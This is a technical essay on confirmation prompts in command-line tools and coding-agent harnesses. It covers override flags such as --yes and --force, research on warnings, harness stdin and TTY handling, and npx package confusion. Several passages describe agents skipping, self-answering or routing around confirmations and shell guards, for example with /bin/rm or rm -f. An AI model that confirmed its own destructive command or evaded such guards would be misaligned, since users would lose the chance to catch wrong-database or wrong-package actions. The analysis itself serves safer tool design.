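Homebrew's recommended install command, `/bin/bash -c "$(curl ...)"`, passes the downloaded script to Bash as an argument instead of piping it in, which leaves standard input connected to the terminal. If someone pipes the script in anyway, it detects that standard input isn't a terminal and warns that it is running in non-interactive mode, according to the installer's source code. It still lists the folders it will create or change, but it doesn't wait for the user to press Return before it starts. In this mode, it also runs `sudo` with an option that makes `sudo` fail if it would need to ask for a password.

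The install script for rustup, the tool that installs the Rust programming language, is piped into a shell, so its standard input isn't a terminal. The script connects `/dev/tty` to the installer it downloads, so a person at a keyboard can still answer the installer's questions. If standard output isn't a terminal either, the script stops with an error that suggests `-y`. Callers can pass that flag through the pipe with `sh -s -- -y`.

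### What does a flag cover?

It is hard to tell from a name like `--yes` or `--force` which questions the flag answers. Fastly, which runs servers that deliver websites, has a command-line tool with four similar-sounding global options. According to Fastly's documentation, `--accept-defaults` takes the default for every prompt except yes/no confirmations, `--auto-yes` answers yes to those, and `--non-interactive` does both. `--quiet` hides most output but, unlike `apt-get -qq`, leaves the prompts in place.

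The entry for `--auto-yes` includes the warning "This may suppress security warnings" but doesn't list which ones. The same page uses the flag in an example that deletes every entry in a store of configuration settings, in batches of 30. A developer who copies that example to avoid the deletion prompt also accepts that the flag may suppress security warnings during the run, including any that a later version of the tool might introduce.

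A flag can also cover less than its name suggests. `drizzle-kit push` compares the tables described in a project's code with those in its database, then changes the database to match. If a change would destroy data, the command asks first, and `--force` skips that question. Drizzle's documentation describes the flag as "auto-accept all data-loss statements".

But `push` can also ask a question that yes or no can't answer. If the code has a new table and no longer has one that is still in the database, a developer may have renamed the old table and want to keep its rows, or may have deleted it and created an unrelated one. The tool can't tell which happened, so it asks.

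In June 2026, a prompt about renamed or dropped tables stopped a CI job at the software project Sim. The job ran `push --force` on a development database that still had two notification tables the code had dropped and lacked a table the code had added. The command crashed with the message "Interactive prompts require a TTY terminal". TheodoreSpeaks explains in *ci(migrations): fail dev schema push with an actionable error on rename/drop prompt* that piping in an answer couldn't have helped, because the code that displays the prompt raises its error before it reads any input. The proposed fix leaves the decision to a person. The job would still fail, but its error message would explain the cause and tell the developer to delete the old tables by hand.

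Drizzle has since added a way to answer these questions individually. According to Drizzle's *Changes in v1*, a script or agent can run the tool in a non-interactive mode and supply each rename or data-loss decision through the `--hints` option. Shopify has also moved away from a single `--force` flag in its command-line tool, which developers use to release apps for online shops. A release can include extensions installed in many shops. Shopify (2026) announced that it would remove `--force` from the release commands in May because the flag skipped confirmation for both adding and deleting extensions, and a deletion can permanently remove data from those shops. The replacements are `--allow-updates` and `--allow-deletes`, so a pipeline that passes only `--allow-updates` can run unattended without being able to delete an extension.

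### The case for skipping the question

People had good reasons to build these switches. jmmv.dev, a programmer's blog, describes starting a long job, leaving for hours, and coming back to find the program stuck on a trivial question. It recommends asking every question at the start, or else at the end, and in either case offering options that turn prompts off. On a build server, nobody is there to answer a prompt. CircleCI stops a job after ten minutes without output, and later steps may also fail if they need a package that was never installed. The Debian Handbook gives the example of a company with many computers and few administrators, which has to upgrade its machines without human intervention.

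On some hosted services, a command that asks for confirmation will run only if you switch the confirmation off. Laravel, a framework for building websites, asks for confirmation before changing a database in production. Its hosting service has a page for running commands that can't show prompts, so the same command fails there. Laravel's instructions are to add `--force` if you are comfortable with the risks.

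The other argument, which is behind Prasad and colleagues' advice to require an explicit option in scripts, is that the flag records a decision. Reviewers of the script could object to that decision, so a prompt at run time would only ask for it again.

At Sim, the test and production databases don't use `push` but apply migration files, one of which listed the tables to delete. The change went through on both without a prompt, while the update to the development database, which relied on `--force`, got stuck. In the Drizzle help thread *Is there a --force option for generating migrations in CI?*, a user wanted to skip the rename question on a build server. The first person to reply asked why the team didn't generate the migration during development and include it in the pull request. A person would then have answered the question, and colleagues could have checked the answer when they reviewed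 the pull request.

This justification assumes that someone wrote the exact command beforehand and checked what it would do. It is strongest for a migration file, which lists the changes themselves. It is weaker for `--yes`, because the changes can differ between runs. For example, `apt-get -y dist-upgrade` removes whichever packages that night's upgrade requires it to remove. It is weaker still for `yes |`, which can approve questions that nobody had read when the team reviewed the script.

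It hardly applies when someone adds the flag on the spot to get past an error. Wolf described `--force-yes` as something added "as a test". The same goes for a coding agent that adds `--yes` to a command it wrote a few seconds earlier.

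## How much did confirmation prompts protect people?

A coding agent that adds `--yes` skips a question that a person at a keyboard would have to answer. If people usually answer such questions without reading them, skipping them removes very little protection.

A confirmation prompt can help people in three ways. It can catch a slip, such as a wrong key or a command run in the wrong folder. It can give them information they didn't have, such as how many files they are about to delete and on which server. It can also make them pause long enough to change their minds.

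Researchers have studied these effects in web browsers, installation dialogs and hospital software. None of these experiments used a command-line prompt, so their results apply only partly to command-line tools.

### Why people say yes

In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Donald Norman distinguishes slips, in which people do something they didn't intend, from mistakes, in which they intend the wrong thing.

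Suppose Norman wants to type a capital W but presses Command-W, the shortcut for closing a window. He expected a letter on the screen, so the dialog box asking him to confirm surprises him, and he cancels. Now suppose he decides to close some temporary notes without saving, but a different window is active. He expects the dialog box this time, so he doesn't read it, and he may lose hours of typing. Norman concludes that warning messages are "surprisingly ineffective against mistakes".

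By this reasoning, a prompt works best when it is unexpected, so the occasional question from `rm` about a write-protected file should get more attention than a question a tool asks on every run.

Norman also thinks that most prompts come at a bad time, because people who have just asked for something are usually sure they want it. They think about the action, such as deleting, rather than the particular file it affects. In 1991 the programmer Ray Duncan reviewed an earlier edition of the book for a programming magazine. His review, *The Design of Everyday Things -- Including Software*, quotes an exchange in which a user twice confirms the deletion of a file called "My-most-important work" and regrets it a moment later. Duncan thought that neither command lines nor graphical interfaces were especially prone to this problem. That was a reviewer's opinion, but it is a reason to take evidence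 from other kinds of software seriously.

### What browser warnings show

The largest data set comes from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which used statistics that Firefox and Chrome collect from consenting users to record what people did after about 25 million security warnings. The browsers warned about sites that spread harmful software (malware), sites that imitate others to steal passwords (phishing), and sites whose identity the browser could not verify (SSL warnings). The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site instead of leaving.

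| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six warnings stopped most people, so people don't ignore every warning. But malware and phishing warnings differ from a typical confirmation prompt because they give people new information, that the site is on a list of dangerous ones, and they are almost never wrong. A prompt like "Delete notes.txt? [y/N]" repeats what the user has just typed, and the user nearly always meant it.

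In that respect it is more like an SSL warning, which often appears because someone has set up a harmless site incorrectly. The most common SSL error made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and people clicked through 82% of the warnings for that error. They clicked through only 57% of the warnings about expired certificates, which were rarer. Akhawe and Felt think this is consistent with people growing tired of warnings they see often. They also note that Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site and Chrome did not, which could explain part of the gap in click-through rates between the browsers.

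Even so, a command-line prompt with a high click-through rate could be useful. Someone who answers yes to a deletion they want has made the right choice. The prompt protects people by stopping unwanted deletions, and click-through rates don't measure how many it stops.

In the study, 47% of the people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds. Extra clicks didn't seem to slow people down much either. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks to bypass, and 84% of the people who made the first two went on to make the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click whatever they need to, although they didn't design the study to test this. If they are right, adding a second "Are you sure?" prompt to a tool does little to protect people.

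Linux users are probably the closest group in the data to people who work on the command line. They clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings and 31% of Chrome's, compared with 9% and 18% for Windows users. But they clicked through a smaller share of Chrome's malware warnings than Windows users did, so this is weak evidence, though it gives no reason to expect experienced users to be more careful.

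### How quickly people stop reading

People stop paying attention to a message they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) deliberately caused habituation by paying people to answer the same dialog box as many times as possible in five minutes. One line in the dialog showed how many times the person had answered. After a while, the researchers replaced that line with an instruction to choose "no" instead of "yes".

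With a plain dialog, only 14% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Yellow highlighting raised this to 15%, although in another of the experiments it had worked well on people seeing it for the first time. When people had to retype the line before they could choose "yes", 73% noticed the change immediately. With an animation followed by an enforced wait, 59% did.

Habituation can also spread to prompts that people have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 600 people sorted pictures of Batman and dismissed a routine message about their score after each one. A fake security warning interrupted them after either the first picture or the fifteenth. One warning, a request to share their location, looked much like the score message. The odds of people accepting it were 2.6 times as high after fifteen pictures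 as after one, equivalent to a rise from about 25% to 46%. There was no clear increase in acceptance for two warnings that looked quite different from the score message.

To check that people weren't simply tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead, and those people took about as long to respond to it late in the task as early on. Terminal prompts may be especially prone to this effect because most look alike. Someone who has approved dozens of package installations may answer a question about deleting a database the same way. But the experiment lasted only about five minutes, while people usually see command-line prompts over weeks or months.

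### Pressing y or typing the name

Some tools ask people to type the name of the thing they are about to delete. Prasad and colleagues recommend this for severe cases, such as deleting an entire remote application, because it is hard to type the name by accident. For moderate cases, such as deleting a folder, they consider an ordinary y/N prompt enough.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested a similar idea with people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game appeared to need a Microsoft plug-in, but some people saw an installation dialog that listed the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain dialog, 44 of 87 people installed the plug-in and couldn't identify the publisher afterwards. Adding a second pop-up with instructions to check the publisher and click OK hardly helped, as 45 of 97 did the same. When people had to retype the publisher's name, only 8 of 96 did. Retyping had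 little effect on installations when the publisher was genuine: 60% of people installed the plug-in, compared with 63% for the plain dialog.

However, another 23 of the 96 people who retyped the name installed the plug-in even though they could identify the fake publisher afterwards. In the researchers' pilot tests, people who did this often said they trusted their antivirus software.

A hospital trial gives better evidence because it measured errors, not just clicks. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 4,028 doctors and other staff to one of three versions of an ordering system. One group had to confirm the patient's displayed name, gender and age with a single click. Another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering. The third group saw no check. The researchers counted orders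 that someone cancelled and quickly placed again for a different patient, which usually means the first order was for the wrong person.

The single click reduced the odds of such an error by 16%, and entering the details reduced them by 40%. The trial covered more than 900,000 ordering sessions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But it counted only errors that staff noticed soon afterwards. The check also came before people wrote their orders, whereas a command-line prompt comes after someone has decided on a command and typed it. A y/N prompt may therefore prevent a smaller share of errors than the single click did, especially if it doesn't show what the command will affect.

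In another hospital study, staff in five emergency departments had to wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the reduction was 30% at first and still 25% two years later, so most of the effect remained after staff had time to get used to the prompt. But the study can't show how much the pause contributed, because it compared error rates before and after the change, and the pause and identity check were introduced together.

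These checks take time. The pause took an estimated 1.5 hours of doctors' time for every error it prevented. According to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, entering the patient's details added 6.6 seconds to each session in Adelman's trial. A similar system took 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for people who were used to it. Such a delay may be acceptable before deleting a production server but not before every package installation. On a command line, people can also paste the name without reading. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues blocked pasting in their experiment for that reason.

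### A reset on the wrong database

On 29 June 2025 a developer, Nélio Bila, was adding something to a database with Prisma. The tool reported that the database's structure didn't match what it expected and suggested `prisma migrate reset`, which deletes everything and rebuilds the database. In *URGENT*, a plea for help in Prisma's community chat, Bila (2025) describes seeing the warning "All data will be lost" and going ahead, believing that this was safe for development. But it was the production database. Bila lost more than 180 research protocols, six months of work, and had no local backup. Someone replied that a paid plan might give access to an automatic backup, but the thread ends before anyone reports whether it worked.

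Bila meant to run the command, so this wasn't a slip. The warning about data loss was accurate, but losing all the data is normal when someone resets a development database, so the warning didn't reveal that this one was production. A pause would have helped only if it had led Bila to check which database the tool was using.

Having to type the database's name might have helped, but only if the name distinguished it from a development database. The connection address in Bila's post contains the name of Prisma's hosting service and an access key. A development database on the same service would probably have had an address that differed only in the key.

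Hawaii's emergency alert system had a similar weakness when an employee sent a false missile alert in January 2018. According to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), the US Federal Communications Commission criticised the software for using the same confirmation steps and wording for drills and real alerts. The prompt therefore couldn't help anyone tell them apart. The commission also objected that one employee could both issue a real alert and confirm it.

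### When the caller is software

An ordinary script benefits from a confirmation prompt only if its programmer planned for one, because the extra time doesn't lead it to reconsider. A coding agent, however, can read the tool's output and choose another command.

This makes the information in a prompt its most useful part for an agent. An agent doesn't press wrong keys, but it can run a command in the wrong folder or connect to the wrong database. To catch these mistakes, it has to compare what the tool is about to do with what the user asked for, so the tool has to name the files or the database. The tool could do this without a prompt, in an error message or a dry run, which shows the planned changes without making them.

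A pause has no obvious value for an agent unless someone else uses the time, such as a person who has to approve the command. If the agent answers the confirmation prompt itself, it both issues and confirms the command, as the employee in Hawaii could.

Retyping a name probably helps an agent less than it helps a person, since an agent can copy the name from the prompt. Prasad and colleagues suggest that scripts should be able to pass the name in advance, with an option such as `--confirm="name-of-thing"`. This could also work for agents, provided the agent takes the name from its instructions. If a user asks an agent to reset a database called `staging` and the tool is connected to `production`, the names won't match, and the tool can refuse even if the agent doesn't notice the difference.

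## What kind of shell do coding agents run commands in?

Whether an agent ever gets a confirmation prompt depends mainly on its harness, the program that runs the model's commands. The model only produces text. The harness starts the shell, sets where standard input comes from and passes the output back to the model. Developers designed most of this setup to keep commands from hanging, but it also determines which of a tool's protections still work.

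### From text to a running command

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a Cloudflare database, and the model decides to run `wrangler d1 migrations apply shop`.

1. The model writes a request to use its shell tool. In Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the reference for developers who build their own harness around the company's Claude models, the request has only two possible fields: the command itself, and an option to restart the shell. The model can't use either to choose whether the tool will find a terminal.
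2. The harness checks whether it may run the command and may ask the user first.
3. It starts a shell, often with something like `bash -c "..."`, and connects the three standard streams.
4. Wrangler looks for a terminal. If it finds none, it skips its confirmation and applies the migrations.
5. The harness collects the output through a pipe or a file and adds it to the text that the model reads before its next step.
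6. If the command takes too long, the harness stops it or carries on without it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends command output to a file. According to Anthropic's documentation as of December 2026, it reads back up to 30,000 characters by default, and the model gets only a preview of a long result, along with the file's location. The model may therefore miss a warning in the middle of a long deployment log unless it opens the file.

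Claude Code gives a command two minutes by default, and the model can request up to ten. When the time runs out, Claude Code normally moves the command to the background and gives the model the location of the output. In a session on the user's own computer, background commands have no time limit, so one waiting for an answer could wait indefinitely. In unattended runs, Claude Code stops such a command after 30 minutes by default, or after ten if the caller started the run with a plain text prompt.

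Other harnesses time out sooner. OpenOxide's *Command Execution*, a study of several agents' source code, found a default timeout of ten seconds in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and two minutes in opencode, an open-source one. A ten-second limit stops a hung prompt quickly, but it also cuts off most builds before they finish.

### What the tool finds on standard input

Claude Code's source code adds `< /dev/null` to most commands. In a pipeline, it adds this only to the first command, so that later commands can still read the output of earlier ones. With input from `/dev/null` and output going to a file, a tool that checks either stream for a terminal won't find one. Wrangler would therefore apply the migrations in the example without a confirmation prompt.

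The code change *Unified execution (#3288)* let Codex run commands on a pseudo-terminal, as an experiment that users had to switch on. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* listed this feature as stable and on by default, except on Windows.

Commands can also run without a pseudo-terminal. The source documentation *codex-utils-pty* (2026) describes a second method that uses ordinary pipes, and a third that closes standard input, so that commands reading it "will see EOF immediately". A later document from the same project, *exec server*, describes a `tty` setting for each process. A tool like BossHogg could therefore ask before a deletion and wait for an answer when it runs on a pseudo-terminal, but delete without asking when it runs with pipes.

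OpenOxide also found that Codex detaches a command from the user's terminal when it captures the output. A program such as `sudo`, which reads passwords from `/dev/tty`, should then fail with an error. If the command were still attached, the program could take over the terminal where the user is typing to Codex.

Google's own pages are inconsistent about whether Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, runs commands in a pseudo-terminal by default. *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI* says it has done so since version 0.9.0. But *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, as it stood in August 2026, tells users to turn on a setting first and warns that interactive commands won't work if the necessary library is missing. Users can check by asking the agent to run `test -t 0 && echo terminal`.

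When Gemini CLI does provide a pseudo-terminal, the user can press Tab and type into the running command. Confirmation prompts appear on the screen, and the user can answer them.

Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* reports that Gemini CLI stopped working for individual accounts on 18 June 2026 but continued for company subscriptions. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) describes Gemini CLI's replacement, Antigravity CLI, as a command-line interface to the platform behind Google's desktop agent. Antigravity CLI may not have kept Gemini CLI's shell behaviour.

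Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is the hardest of the four to classify. Tech Dev Notes' *pages/agent/tools/terminal.txt* (2026), a copy of Cursor's documentation from 26 June, says the agent runs commands "directly in your terminal". In a forum thread, a Cursor employee describes a fresh non-interactive shell for each command. Both could be true, since a non-interactive shell can still have a terminal on standard input, as it does when someone runs a script from a keyboard.

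| Harness | Standard input | Pseudo-terminal | Variables it sets | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `/dev/null` for most commands | Not for ordinary commands | `CLAUDECODE=1` | December 2026; source code undated |
| Codex | Pseudo-terminal, pipe or closed, depending on the command | Available by default, except on Windows | `CODEX_THREAD_ID`, and `CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED=1` if it restricts the network | January to April 2026; variables undated |
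| Gemini CLI | Pseudo-terminal if the setting is on | Available; Google's pages differ on the default | `GEMINI_CLI=1` | August 2026 |
| Cursor | Unclear, though users have seen commands wait for a y or n | Unclear | `CURSOR_AGENT` | June 2026; user reports undated |

### How tools can recognise an agent

The variables in the table let a program detect that an agent started it. Google gives this as the purpose of `GEMINI_CLI`. According to Cursor's documentation, users can check `CURSOR_AGENT` in their shell's startup file and skip decorative themes that garble the output the agent reads.

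These markers are not very reliable. In *Cursor CLI is not setting CURSOR_AGENT=1 environment variable while executing bash commands*, a user found the variable missing from a version released in August 2025. A reply said someone had removed it by accident and that it would return in the next update. Until then, a tool that relied on the variable would have taken Cursor's agent for an ordinary caller. The package-search tool that skips its questions for agents looks for `CODEX` and `CODEX_CI`, but neither is among the names OpenOxide traced in Codex.

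According to *Environment variables*, a copy of Anthropic's reference page, Claude Code also sets `CLAUDECODE` in tmux sessions. tmux is a program that keeps terminal sessions open so that people can return to them. A person who connects to a session that the agent started and types a command there would look like an agent to any tool that checks for that variable.

Variables that switch off confirmations can be passed on the same way. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, a project can keep variables in a settings file that applies to everyone working on it. If one developer puts `PULUMI_SKIP_CONFIRMATIONS` there to get past an error, colleagues' agents should inherit it, and Pulumi would no longer require `--yes` from them. Supabase ignores `SUPABASE_YES` in a project's `.env` file, but it would have no obvious way to ignore the variable if Claude Code set it, because it would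 look like one set in the user's shell.

Codex filters the environment more. According to OpenOxide, Codex clears the environment and rebuilds it without variables whose names contain words like `SECRET` or `TOKEN`. Its strictest options pass on either a short list of basics, such as the user's home folder, or nothing.

An agent can also set these variables itself, but in Claude Code an `export` now lasts for only one command. In early 2025, all commands shared one session and variables persisted, according to the model instructions reproduced in *BashTool*. An agent that exported `NONINTERACTIVE=1` for one command could then have accidentally switched off later confirmations, as a person can. This can still happen when developers use Anthropic's Bash tool in their own harness, because the tool keeps one session open until the model requests a restart.

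### Guards in startup files

Some people protect themselves with an alias, a short name that the shell replaces with other text. With `alias rm='rm -i'` in a startup file, typing `rm notes.txt` runs `rm -i notes.txt`, which asks before deleting the file.

Bash reads `~/.bashrc`, where users usually define aliases, when it starts an interactive shell. Zsh, the default shell on macOS, does the same with `~/.zshrc`, and reads `~/.zshenv` every time it starts. If a harness runs `bash -c 'rm notes.txt'`, Bash normally skips `~/.bashrc`, so it doesn't load an alias that makes `rm` ask for confirmation, and `rm` deletes the file. A pseudo-terminal wouldn't help, because `rm` wouldn't prompt without the alias. A missing alias is also harder to notice than a skipped prompt, because it leaves no trace in the output, whereas Pulumi prints an error when it can't prompt.

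Gemini CLI runs commands without these guards. On macOS and Linux it uses `bash -c`, even if the user's own shell is Zsh, and on Windows it starts PowerShell with an option that skips the user's profile.

Claude Code tries to keep them. It reads `~/.bashrc` or `~/.zshrc` and applies the aliases, functions and shell options it captures to the commands it runs. The result is a little odd in the case of `rm`:

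```
the model's command:        rm notes.txt
after the alias:            rm -i notes.txt
standard input:             /dev/null
what rm reads:              end of file, not a yes
result:                     file kept, exit status 0
```

Because the status is 0, the model may treat the file as deleted, or it may notice the unanswered prompt in the output and retry with `rm -f`. The retry works because the alias expands it to `rm -i -f`, and under POSIX rules a later `-f` cancels an earlier `-i`. For the same reason, the alias gives no protection against `rm -rf build`, whether an agent or a person runs it.

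The alias may not reach Claude Code on some machines. Ubuntu's standard `~/.bashrc` begins with lines that make bash skip the rest of the file if the shell isn't interactive. Claude Code reads the file from a non-interactive shell, so it would presumably miss any alias further down.

Codex takes a snapshot of the user's shell by default. OpenAI says this is for speed, and its description doesn't mention aliases. Codex also allows login shells, which read a different startup file that often loads `~/.bashrc`. Even then, Bash ignores aliases in a non-interactive shell unless the `expand_aliases` option is on. Bash functions don't have this restriction, so a guard written as a function is more likely to still work.

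Cursor works in two phases, according to an employee's answer in *Cursor terminal documentation missing non-interactive agent shell configuration guidance*. It first captures the state of a shell that has read `~/.zshrc`. It then runs each command in a new shell that reads only `~/.zshenv`. The employee recommends `~/.zshenv` for anything that has to be available while commands run, which suggests that people shouldn't count on a guard in `~/.zshrc`. They could put one in the other file:

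```bash
# ~/.zshenv
if [[ -n "$CURSOR_AGENT" ]]; then
  rm() { echo "rm is off for agents: ask the user" >&2; return 1; }
fi
```

This refuses instead of asking, so it doesn't need anyone at the keyboard, and it also catches `rm -rf`. But it would have failed in the release that was missing `CURSOR_AGENT`, and an agent can still get around it with `/bin/rm`.

Two other harnesses start an interactive shell on purpose. The agent in the Zed editor does so with standard input taken from `/dev/null`, as tests in the code change *terminal* show, so an aliased `rm` should end the same way as in Claude Code. When the user of Aider, an older open-source agent, is at a terminal, Aider connects the command directly to that terminal without a timeout, according to OpenOxide's reading of the code. The user can then answer the confirmation prompt from an aliased `rm`, but only while they are there to do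 so.

### What agents are told about prompts

Harness developers also deal with interactive prompts by instructing the model in the system prompt, the text they put before every conversation. opencode's system prompt for Google's Gemini models tells the model to avoid commands that are likely to need a person's input, and to use `npm init -y` instead of `npm init`. If a command has no non-interactive version, the model should remind the user that interactive commands "may cause hangs until canceled by the user".

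The rule probably comes from Google. *Gemini CLI*, an undated third-party summary of the prompt for Google's agent of that name, gives the same advice with the same `npm` example. *System prompt for Gemini CLI* (Willison, 2025) includes a copy of the prompt, which opens in nearly the same words as opencode's.

The instruction addresses a problem described in the forum thread *The cursor agent doesn't support "interactive" commands*. A user complained there that Cursor's agent sometimes hung on a y/n question, "even in yolo mode", the setting in which it runs commands without asking for permission. Another user recommended a rule telling the agent to prefer non-interactive commands and to put a 60-second limit on every command, so that it would notice a hang and try again.

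Limits like that can also mislead an agent. In the other Cursor thread, a user described commands that started slowly because they first had to set up a development environment. Cursor's agent often mistook the delay for a fault and began inventing workarounds. The employee advised telling the agent to wait at least two minutes.

CLI Agent Spec's *Interactivity & TTY Requirements*, a guide for people who build command-line tools, rates hanging prompts as critical because the agent times out without a useful error. A prompt that reads from `/dev/null` doesn't hang, because the read ends immediately, though the guide describes it as waiting forever. The guide is right that a pager, a program that shows long text one screen at a time, can wait for a key press if the harness provides a pseudo-terminal, and that a tool that opens `/dev/tty` can still block.

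The guide advises agents to search a tool's help text for options such as `--yes` and `--no-input` and pass all that apply. It describes `--yes` as confirming every prompt, and `--no-input` as making the tool fail if it would need an answer. An agent that only wants to avoid a hang needs `--no-input`. Adding `--yes` also approves whatever the tool asks to confirm.

opencode's example hides this difference because `npm init -y` is harmless. It creates a small file describing a new project, which anyone can edit later. `prisma migrate reset --force` is also the non-interactive version of a command, and it deletes a database. The instruction to prefer non-interactive versions makes no exception for commands like that.

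opencode's prompt puts the safeguard elsewhere. The model should explain commands that change files, but it shouldn't ask for permission, because the user will see a confirmation dialogue from the harness. That is reasonable if the dialogue appears and the user reads it, but it comes too early to replace the tool's own question. A user who approves `apt-get -y dist-upgrade` in the harness, for example, does so before `apt-get` has worked out which packages it would remove.

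### When the model answers

Some harnesses, including Codex, can instead give the agent a pseudo-terminal, where the tool shows its prompt and the model types the answer. The tool can't tell this answer from a person's. Unlike with `--yes`, the model has a chance to read the question, and it may stop if the prompt lists an unexpected name. But it is still confirming its own command, as the employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert was able to do. If the user approves `pulumi up` before Pulumi shows its planned changes, and the model then types yes, no person has agreed to those changes.

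## Does an agent lose the npx install prompt without noticing?

Developers can run a JavaScript tool once by typing `npx` and the tool's name. npx comes with npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. If the tool isn't on the machine, npx downloads a package from npm's public registry and runs it straight away, with the same access to files and credentials as the person who typed the command. Anyone can publish a package under an unclaimed name, so using the wrong name can run a stranger's code.

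In a terminal, npx prompts for confirmation before downloading a package it doesn't have, but without a terminal it downloads the package without prompting, so an agent running it that way loses the prompt. npm documents both behaviours, and the source code and much of the discussion behind them are public.

### How the prompt arrived and then shrank

When npm launched npx in 2017, it had no install prompt. npm's *Introducing npx* presents automatic installation as a convenience, but it also mentions typosquatting, which is registering a name that people are likely to type by mistake. Because of typosquatting, an optional feature that let users type a tool's name without `npx` wouldn't install anything new unless they also gave a version number.

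In 2020 npm rewrote npx for version 7 and made it ask before every new installation. According to npm's documentation, the aim was to prevent "security and user-experience problems from mistyping package names".

Before the final release, BethGriggs (2020), in *[BUG] npx behavior in CI environments*, pointed out the likely effect on build servers, where many jobs ran their tests through npx. Adding `-y` would answer the new prompt, but npm 6 rejected that flag with an error, so a job that had to run under both versions would have needed extra logic.

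As a compromise, the maintainers made npx skip the prompt when there was no terminal and print a warning instead, so that people would still find out about the installation. NewReleases' *github npm/cli v7.0.0-rc.4* (2020), a copy of the release notes, dates this change to 9 October.

After npm 7 came out, users reported that the prompt was still breaking their CI jobs. A maintainer replied that the team had relied on the terminal check and missed some edge cases. Presumably the affected CI services, such as Buildkite, gave their jobs a pseudo-terminal. npm's *Release v7.0.6* (2020), dated 27 October, describes the fix, pull request 2047, as "skip the prompt when in a known ci environment".

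npm's current documentation has the same rule: if standard input is not a terminal, or npx detects CI, "--yes is assumed". The protection against mistyped names therefore fails open in both cases. That probably does little harm in CI, where a mistyped name would usually have caused an error the first time the job ran, but an agent may have only just made up the command.

### One wrong name in two shells

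dependency-cruiser is a package that analyses how the files in a project depend on each other. The command it provides is called `depcruise`. In a project that has the package installed, `npx depcruise src` works every time, so a developer could easily take `depcruise` for the package's name. Suppose someone runs the same command in a fresh copy of the project, before installing its packages.

V.M. (2026), in *npx Used Confusion and It’s Super Effective*, follows such a command through the source code of npm 11.15.0:

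1. npx looks for a command called `depcruise` in the project's folder and the folders above it, then among the commands installed for the whole machine.
2. It looks for an installed package with that name.
3. It looks in its own cache, where it keeps packages from earlier npx runs.
4. If it finds nothing, it treats the command's name as a package name and goes to the registry for `depcruise`, which is not the package the developer wants.

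V.M., who writes for the security firm Lupin & Holmes, calls this npx confusion. Packages published under an organisation's name, such as `@company/tool`, are especially prone to it because a command's name can't contain a slash and so never matches the package's full name.

Reduced to its outline, the code that decides about the download looks like this:

```
if the caller passed --no:
    stop with an error
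else if the caller passed --yes:
    install
else if standard input is not a terminal, or this looks like CI:
    warn "... not found and will be installed: depcruise@1.0.0"
    install
else:
    ask "Ok to proceed? (y)"     # Enter alone counts as yes
```

npx shows a person at a keyboard the package's name and version and asks whether to install it. A developer who thought the tool was already installed may wonder why npx is asking, and can type n to cancel before any new code runs.

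Suppose a user asks Claude Code to check the project's dependencies, and the model writes the same command. The harness may ask the user for permission, although on several of Anthropic's paid plans a classifier makes most of these decisions by default. The request shows only `npx depcruise src`, because npx hasn't looked for the package yet, so someone who approves it may not realize that it will install anything. The harness then connects standard input to `/dev/null`, so npx prints its warning, downloads the package and runs it. The model reads the warning in the output, after the code has run.

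The agent still receives much of the information in the prompt, including the package name and version, but it loses the chance to decline the install. If the model had added `-y` (short for `--yes`), as some harnesses encourage for non-interactive commands, it would have lost the information too, because npx doesn't print the warning when that flag is passed.

After an agent runs a package with npx, the package stays in npx's cache, so a person who later types the same command from the same account will probably see neither the install prompt nor the warning, at least until a new version comes out.

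Other harnesses run npx under different conditions. Anthropic's sample code for building a harness connects standard input to a pipe. *Bash tool runtime*, a copy of another coding agent's documentation, describes a harness that runs commands in a pseudo-terminal and sets `CI=1`. The table shows how npm's rule applies to these shells if the caller passes neither `--yes` nor `--no`.

| Shell | Standard input | `CI` set? | What npx does about a missing package |
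|---|---|---|---|
| A person's terminal | Terminal | No | Asks |
| The same terminal after `export CI=true` | Terminal | Yes | Warns and installs |
| Claude Code, most commands | `/dev/null` | No | Warns and installs |
| Anthropic's sample harness | Pipe | No | Warns and installs |
| Codex, on a pseudo-terminal | Pseudo-terminal | No, unless the user sets it | Asks, and the model can answer |
| The agent in *Bash tool runtime* | Pseudo-terminal | Yes | Warns and installs |

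### Names that nobody had claimed

Wrong names like `depcruise` are common in documentation and scripts. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes trying a database library in July 2025. Its instructions said to run `npx mikro-orm-esm`, which failed because no package had that name. If an attacker had registered the name, everyone who followed the instructions could have run the attacker's code.

Eriksen works for Aikido, a security company that keeps a full copy of the npm registry. Eriksen searched the README and `package.json` files of every package for `npx` commands and checked which package names were missing from the registry. Eriksen then registered 128 missing names, 14 in July 2025 and the rest in January 2026, and tracked their downloads.

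The packages received 121,539 downloads over seven months. Three of them accounted for 79%: `openapi-generator-cli` with 48,356, `cucumber-js` with 32,110 and `depcruise` with 15,637. Each shares its name with a real tool that is published under a different package name. npm rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones, but that check targets misspellings and didn't stop Eriksen from registering these.

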